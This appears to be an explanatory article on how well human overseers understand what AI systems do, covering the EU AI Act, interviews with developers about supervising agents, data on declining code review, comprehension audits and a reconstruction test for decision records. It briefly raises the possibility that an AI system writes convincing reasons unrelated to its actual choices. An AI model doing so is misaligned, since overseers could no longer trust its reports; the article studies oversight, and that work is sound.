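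Speed may therefore explain much of the benefit, as Kambhamettu and colleagues acknowledge. The novelty of the software or its brief examples may also have helped. They reply that the Lean version makes the quick examples possible. Having to decide what to try and predict what would happen probably also helped the students, since it resembles the self-explanation that helped students learn from ordinary proofs. A chatbot allows this too, but it also makes it easy to ask for a summary and stop there.

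So far the method suits only short undergraduate proofs about numbers. For one proof in the study, the software recovered 19 of the 22 links between steps. In other trials, the Lean version sometimes used a different argument from the text. A wrong worked example could do more harm than a wrong link, which wastes a reader's time, because readers may trust the example more if it is backed by Lean. Kambhamettu and colleagues suggest that teaching staff spot-check important proofs before students use them.

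Nobody tested what the students remembered later or whether they could write a related proof themselves. This matters because the software does the substitutions for the reader. The researchers regard that work as a distraction from the real difficulty of seeing why each step holds. But for a beginner still learning algebra, doing the substitutions by hand may be part of learning to read a proof.

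## How much must a human overseer understand?

Someone studying a proof can experiment with it for as long as they like, but someone supervising an AI system at work usually has less time and can often meet the formal requirements of the job by clicking "approve". Suppose two loan officers have to review the rejections that a bank's model proposes, and both confirm every one. The bank's log would look the same for both, even if only one of them could give the reason for each rejection and say what change in the application would have reversed it.

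Lumbroso defines a rubber stamp as an approval the overseer would have given whatever the output contained. A one-word approval can still follow real deliberation if the reasoning is on record and the approver has read it. On this view, the failure is to approve something when nobody could retrieve the reasoning behind it.

Lumbroso's main example comes from criminal courts. Virginia uses a risk score to recommend some nonviolent offenders for alternatives to prison. Judges received the recommendation as a ticked box on a cover sheet. They had to give written reasons only for sentences outside the state's guidelines, and they could follow or ignore the recommendation while staying within those guidelines. In 2024 Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges gave Black defendants sentences 12–24% longer than those they gave white defendants with the same risk score. The pattern showed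 up only in the statistics, because judges did not have to record their reasons for these choices. Lumbroso concedes that written reasons might not have reduced the gap, since people can invent reasons after they decide.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets out the human oversight that high-risk AI systems need. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply the system in such a way that the people who oversee it are able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

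1. properly understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies
2. remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output
3. interpret its output correctly
4. decide not to use it, or override its output
5. intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

The first and third items concern comprehension most directly. A loan officer might need to know that the model is unreliable for self-employed applicants, and what a score of 0.7 means. The list does not require the officer to be able to explain how the model reached a particular decision.

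Article 14 does not specify how much understanding counts as "proper", or how to test for it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes setting a clear standard for this as an unsolved challenge. Article 14 also requires providers to make understanding possible, but does not require overseers to demonstrate it. Article 26(2) makes the organisation using the system responsible for its overseers' competence, training, authority and support, as *EU AI Act human oversight* explains.

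The most precise rule in Article 14 covers systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border authorities. The rule requires only verification, since two people can agree that a face matches a photograph without knowing anything about the system's weaknesses.

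None of these high-risk duties applies yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an amendment to the Act, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring. The duties for AI in products that EU safety law already covers will follow on 2 August 2028. Regulators and companies therefore have about a year to work out what a loan officer has to know.

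### How developers supervise software agents

Programmers already supervise AI agents, which can plan a task, edit files and run programs on their own. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 programmers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve of them used agents every day, and 13 had at least seven years' programming experience. The researchers asked what they did before, during and after an agent's work, and grouped the answers into four kinds of oversight:

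| Kind of oversight | When | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Control in advance | before giving the agent a task | list what the agent must never delete |
| Joint planning | before the agent starts work | agree on a design and split the task into small parts |
| Live monitoring | while the agent works | read its log and stop it if it goes round in circles |
| Review afterwards | when the agent has finished | read the changes and run tests |

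Participants rarely monitored agents live, probably because they gave the agents small tasks that finished quickly. They talked most about reviewing the finished code, which was hard because they had not written it. One spent "quite a bit of time" working out how to change something as small as a font size. Another read and approved every line, because colleagues making decisions in a meeting might rely on them to know exactly how the code worked.

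Many of the others used shortcuts. They assumed that an agent had followed its plan, so they checked the plan instead of the code. They took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, and they skimmed summaries for anything odd. They also tended to trust the agent on subjects they knew little about. One participant, who had not known the programming language Go a month earlier, released a feature written in it after reviewing every line and finding that the code "looked legit". A rule requiring people to read what they approve would not have helped, because this developer had already done so.

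Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, since nobody can follow everything an agent does. They did not measure how many errors developers missed by using them. Twelve of the participants worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, and agents now take on much longer tasks than they did in 2025. The interviews are good evidence that experienced developers often approve code they don't fully understand, but not of how common this is.

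### Are people reading less of what they approve?

At AI companies, the code that people approve may help train or control the next model. Bodkin and colleagues collected statements from staff there. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in 2026, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". A colleague who posts as "roon" said that staff now had no choice but to ask one copy of GPT-6 Astra to read another's output, although people had still been reading the code about one model generation earlier. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

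Company figures are consistent with these three remarks, which are too few to generalize from. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises it, corrects its course and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do all of this without understanding the result.

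They also measured how people review code in public. On the code-sharing site GitHub, a programmer proposes a change in a "pull request", and colleagues can comment on it before it becomes part of the project. The researchers examined 2,135 AI-related projects from 224 organisations, comparing the first three months of 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026.

The share of changes that another person had reviewed stayed at roughly 80% for changes with no sign of AI use. It was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with detectable AI use, but this gap disappeared when the researchers gave more weight to projects with more contributors. Review comments fell much more clearly, from about 4 per thousand lines of code in early 2024 to about 1.8 on changes with no sign of AI use and 1.4 on changes with it by June 2026. The decline was similar in the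 332 projects that were active throughout, so new projects joining the sample were not the only cause.

One explanation is that reviewers are spreading the same amount of attention over more code. The typical regular contributor submitted 2.83 times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in early 2024. If reviewers write 40% as many comments per line on 2.83 times as many lines, they write about 1.1 times as many comments as before. The comparison is rough because the two figures do not cover exactly the same changes.

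But a fall in comments doesn't prove a fall in comprehension. A reviewer may understand a change and have nothing to say, or leave five comments on variable names without understanding it. The line counts include automatically generated files, which few people would comment on. The detection methods also miss much AI use, so some of the changes "with no sign of AI" certainly involved it. And programmers at AI companies may review private code differently. Bodkin and colleagues accept that an auditor can use such figures only to decide where to look.

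The share of changes that were reviewed fell from about half in early 2024 to less than 30% among 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter. The researchers picked these accounts by volume alone and did not check whether AI had written the code.

### Bainbridge's irony of automation

People who do less of the work may also become worse at supervising it. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply it to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. The more an automated system can do, the less its operator practises the task and keeps track of what is happening. But the operator still has to take over when the system fails. A programmer whose agents fix all the routine bugs will face only the bugs the agents couldn't fix, and will have had little recent practice.

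Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents make this worse. Agents prompt people for permission so often that they stop paying attention to what they approve. Agents also produce plans, logs and code faster than anyone can read them. Laws and guidelines list what overseers must be able to do, but include little about whether a person can realistically do it at every decision.

The experiment in which programmers learned less about a new library when they had an AI assistant fits this argument, although it tested learning a skill rather than losing one. Mitchell and colleagues also cite the study of brain activity during essay writing, which is much weaker evidence. Bainbridge's mechanism is plausible, and research on older kinds of automation supports it, but it is still unclear how quickly an experienced programmer loses the ability to supervise an agent.

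If she was right, a more accurate AI system does not solve the problem. People get less practice when failures are rarer, so they may be least prepared for the ones that remain.

### A minimum level of understanding

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that every overseer should keep a minimum level of understanding, which they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. It depends on the job and consists of three abilities:

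- **Verification:** finding unsupported steps and contradictions in an output, instead of asking only whether it sounds right.
- **Reconstruction:** rebuilding the reasoning behind an output under time pressure, without AI.
- **Boundary awareness:** recognising when evidence is missing or a case is outside the system's limits, and stopping or asking for help.

Oversight requires several abilities, and being good at one does not make up for lacking another. A doctor who notices that an AI's recommendation contradicts a patient's chart may still be unable to work out what to do instead.

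Organisations would periodically test these abilities without AI. Programmers might have to find the cause of a planted bug, and doctors might review charts with planted errors. Lin and colleagues do not ask people to keep every manual skill, so a programmer need not remember a language's exact syntax. Their distinction is less clear in medicine. They say doctors need not be able to diagnose patients without AI, but in one of their tests, doctors must list the possible diagnoses unaided, which is a large part of diagnosis.

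They also argue that oversight collapses suddenly when understanding falls below the threshold. They illustrate this with a diagram but offer no measurements, and a gradual decline seems just as likely. Regular tests would be useful in either case, but if the decline is gradual, the pass mark would depend on how much risk an organisation is willing to accept, and no experiment could determine it.

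Their most practical proposal is that when someone cannot reach the minimum level of understanding, the organisation should redesign the system, change the person's role (for example by adding a second reviewer), or give the responsibility to people who can understand the work. Otherwise, it is keeping someone in the process mainly to take the blame. An employer can act on this without knowing exactly where the minimum lies, because some people are clearly below it, such as a loan officer who can't explain a single rejection.

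### Comprehension audits

Lin and colleagues leave the tests and any corrective action to each organisation. They do not describe an independent examiner, or a rule that work must stop after a failure. Bodkin and colleagues add both for companies that use AI to develop more advanced AI. Their comprehension audits work as follows:

1. **Selection.** Independent auditors with long-term access to the company follow its code, experiments and releases. They choose a contribution, such as a completed experiment or a change to how a model is trained. They may choose it because it is important, because people seem to have paid it little attention, or at random.
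2. **Preparation.** The auditors study the code, results and decision records without telling the people responsible. They then call a meeting at short notice.
3. **Examination.** For up to about 90 minutes, the contributors explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display material, but not to analyse it or to produce answers. The auditors try to establish what the contributors understood when they did the work.
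4. **Grading.** The result is a pass, a conditional pass with a deadline for improvement, or a failure. One critical gap is enough for a failure.
5. **Appeal.** The contributors can ask for corrections to a draft report and then appeal to a review board. The board relies mainly on the original meeting, so that nobody gains extra time to study. Any restrictions stay in place during the appeal.
6. **Pause.** After a failure, the team stops developing the contribution, and the company must not release anything that depends on it, even for internal use. The pause ends when the auditors confirm that the team has fixed the problem. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its permission to release work, and the company has to withdraw the affected releases.

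The contributors do not have to understand everything equally well. Bodkin and colleagues set three tiers:

| Required understanding | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | the design, how the software behaves, and the process the team followed |
| Familiarity | the main findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited understanding | the inside of the AI model and the root causes of its behaviour |

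The third tier makes the audit feasible, because nobody can yet fully explain why a large model behaves as it does. It also limits what passing the audit can mean, since a team could explain exactly how it trained a model and still be unable to predict what the model will do.

The paper includes two fictional audits, which Claude Fable drafted and the researchers edited. In the first, a team has built a program that tests versions of a model and automatically passes the best one to other teams. An auditor asks what happens if a test run stops early. The team leader says the program leaves it out of the ranking. In fact, the program fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. Nobody in the room knows whether this has ever happened, and the team fails the audit, although its code had passed every automated test and a colleague had reviewed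 every change.

In the second case, an engineer repeated a test after getting a strange result and reported only the repeat. The engineer can list the possible causes but cannot justify ignoring the first run. The team passes with advice to be more careful, because the audit grades understanding, not scientific judgement. Two auditors could easily disagree about this case. Bodkin and colleagues plan to measure such disagreements in a pilot, with a target of at least 90% agreement.

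Audits are better at detecting a widespread loss of understanding than a single badly understood component. If a share f of all contributions would fail an audit, n random audits find at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − f)^n. When a quarter would fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding one. When only one in twenty would fail, it takes 90 audits, so the auditors would have to look for warning signs instead of choosing contributions at random.

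### Lumbroso's reconstruction test

Lumbroso proposes testing the written record of a decision instead of questioning the people behind it. The record should state the options, the recommended choice, the reasons for it, how confident its author is, and what would change the decision.

One of his examples is about how a phone app should keep its users logged in. It could use temporary passes that it renews regularly, or a central server could check every request. The record recommends temporary passes, because they suit phone apps. It adds that the central server would be the better choice if a security review required a cancelled login to stop working at the very next request. The test of this record has two parts:

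1. A second reader, who took no part in the decision, sees only the record and predicts what the AI would choose if something changed. If the security review makes that demand, the reader should predict the central server. If only the app's colours change, the reader should predict the same choice as before.
2. Somebody gives the original task to the same AI model again, with and without the change, but does not show it the record. The reader's predictions are right if the model's choices match them.

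The second part is necessary because an AI system might learn to write convincing reasons that have nothing to do with its choices. This part resembles the test in which people predict whether a bank's model would accept the same applicant if their debts were smaller. Lumbroso treats a wrong prediction as a reason to investigate rather than as proof that the record is false, because the model may give different answers on different runs.

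Many records may fail before anyone reaches the second part. Lumbroso checked ten statements from his own projects that were supposed to identify what would change a decision. All ten instead described the consequences of being wrong, such as "we would lose a week". A reader can't predict anything from that. This small sample comes from one person's projects, but other teams could easily repeat the check.

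A record can pass the whole test without any overseer understanding the decision. The second reader may be another AI model, and the person who approved the decision may never have opened the record. A comprehension audit is needed to check whether anyone responsible knows the grounds for the decision, because the test only checks that those grounds are available.

### Objections and replies

None of the three proposals has been tested. Bodkin and colleagues are looking for a company to host a trial, Lin and colleagues present a framework without testing it, and Lumbroso has not run the reconstruction test even on his own example. The closest precedents Bodkin and colleagues mention are licensing examinations for nuclear reactor operators and aircraft pilots. These examinations show that an industry can require people to demonstrate understanding, but scientists understand reactors and aircraft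 much better than they understand large AI models.

An obvious objection is that such tests take time. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that the proposed pilot of 22 audits over three months would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting the work of training the auditors and giving them access. That is little time for a large AI company. But staff would need more time than that to understand everything they might have to explain, and the estimate leaves this out. If they now approve more code than they can read, they would have to approve less. Bodkin and colleagues want audits to counteract the pressure to automate more, so for them this is part of the purpose. They admit that competition could lead companies to weaken the audits, and suggest that governments eventually make them compulsory.

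Lin and colleagues answer the same objection by saying that short checks are often enough, and that a system should interrupt people only when a case is new, uncertain or high-stakes. Under Lumbroso's proposal, auditors would test only a sample of records, but somebody would still have to write a record for every important choice. He did not measure how long that takes.

People might also study for the audit. Bodkin and colleagues rely on short notice, unexpected follow-up questions and a promise not to punish individuals, which gives people less reason to cheat. A contributor who studies all night before an audit and then answers every question does understand the work, but didn't when they approved it. Auditors may struggle to detect this, even with records from the time of approval. Still, an audit achieves much of its purpose if fear of it makes people study their work before they approve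 it.

Lin and colleagues expect people to give stock answers if a system asks them the same questions every day, so they recommend questions specific to each task. The reconstruction test is harder to prepare for, because the examiner chooses the changes after the author has finished the record.

One objection is that nobody understands all of the work in a large project. Physicists have long relied on colleagues for parts of a result that they could not produce themselves, and it would be strange to ask more of programmers. Bodkin and colleagues therefore require only that each important aspect have at least one person who can explain it. If an expert leaves, the people who build on that expert's work get a limited time to learn it, such as two months for an important system.

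*Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) sets a more demanding standard for a group, whose members must also be able to find and combine each other's expertise, examine their disagreements, and keep their shared understanding up to date as people come and go. Many faults arise where two people's work meets. For example, one programmer may know how the ranking program scores a run, and another may know when runs stop early, but neither may realise that an unfinished run can win. An audit would catch this only if somebody asked a question that connected the two facts.

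### When a mechanical check is better

A machine is sometimes a better checker than a person. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, describe formal proof as the purest case of output that a machine can check. A person who read all 17 million lines of the original Riemann proof would probably miss errors that Lean would catch. If a company refused to use a theorem until an employee understood the proof, it would add a lot of work and very little reliability.

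Bodkin and colleagues reply that one AI system's review of another is no substitute for human understanding, because nobody has proved that such reviews are adequate. Lin and colleagues reply that people must still be able to deal with rare failures. These are good objections to letting AI models supervise each other. But if somebody has read the formal statement, they are weak objections to relying on a proof checker, because the evidence that it is reliable is much stronger.

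Few tasks have a checker as good as Lean. Ding and colleagues examined 24 systems that carry out research automatically, most of them built on language models. Developers had released the code for 83% of the systems, but for only 38% had they released the random seeds or detailed logs needed to reproduce a run. For most of these systems, an outsider could not exactly repeat a run, let alone prove that the system's conclusions were right.

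Software tests fall in between. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed suggested that people could stop reading AI-written code if they took full responsibility for the tests. They would then have to understand what the software should do, but not how it does it. This is reasonable for a program that converts dates from one format to another, where a few thousand examples cover nearly everything that could go wrong. It is riskier for the fictional ranking program, because its tests all passed and nobody had thought to test a run that stopped early.

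How much an overseer has to understand also depends on what they will do next. The programmer Geoffrey Litt argues that people should understand code well enough to keep taking part in its development with the AI model (reported in Willison, 2026). Someone who only needs to know whether a finished program converts dates correctly can rely on the tests, but someone deciding what to build next also needs to know how the program works.

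The loan officer has no equivalent of Lean, because no program can establish that a rejection was fair. In a useful test, the officer would review real and altered applications without AI help, say which ones the model is likely to get wrong and why, and decide when to overrule it.
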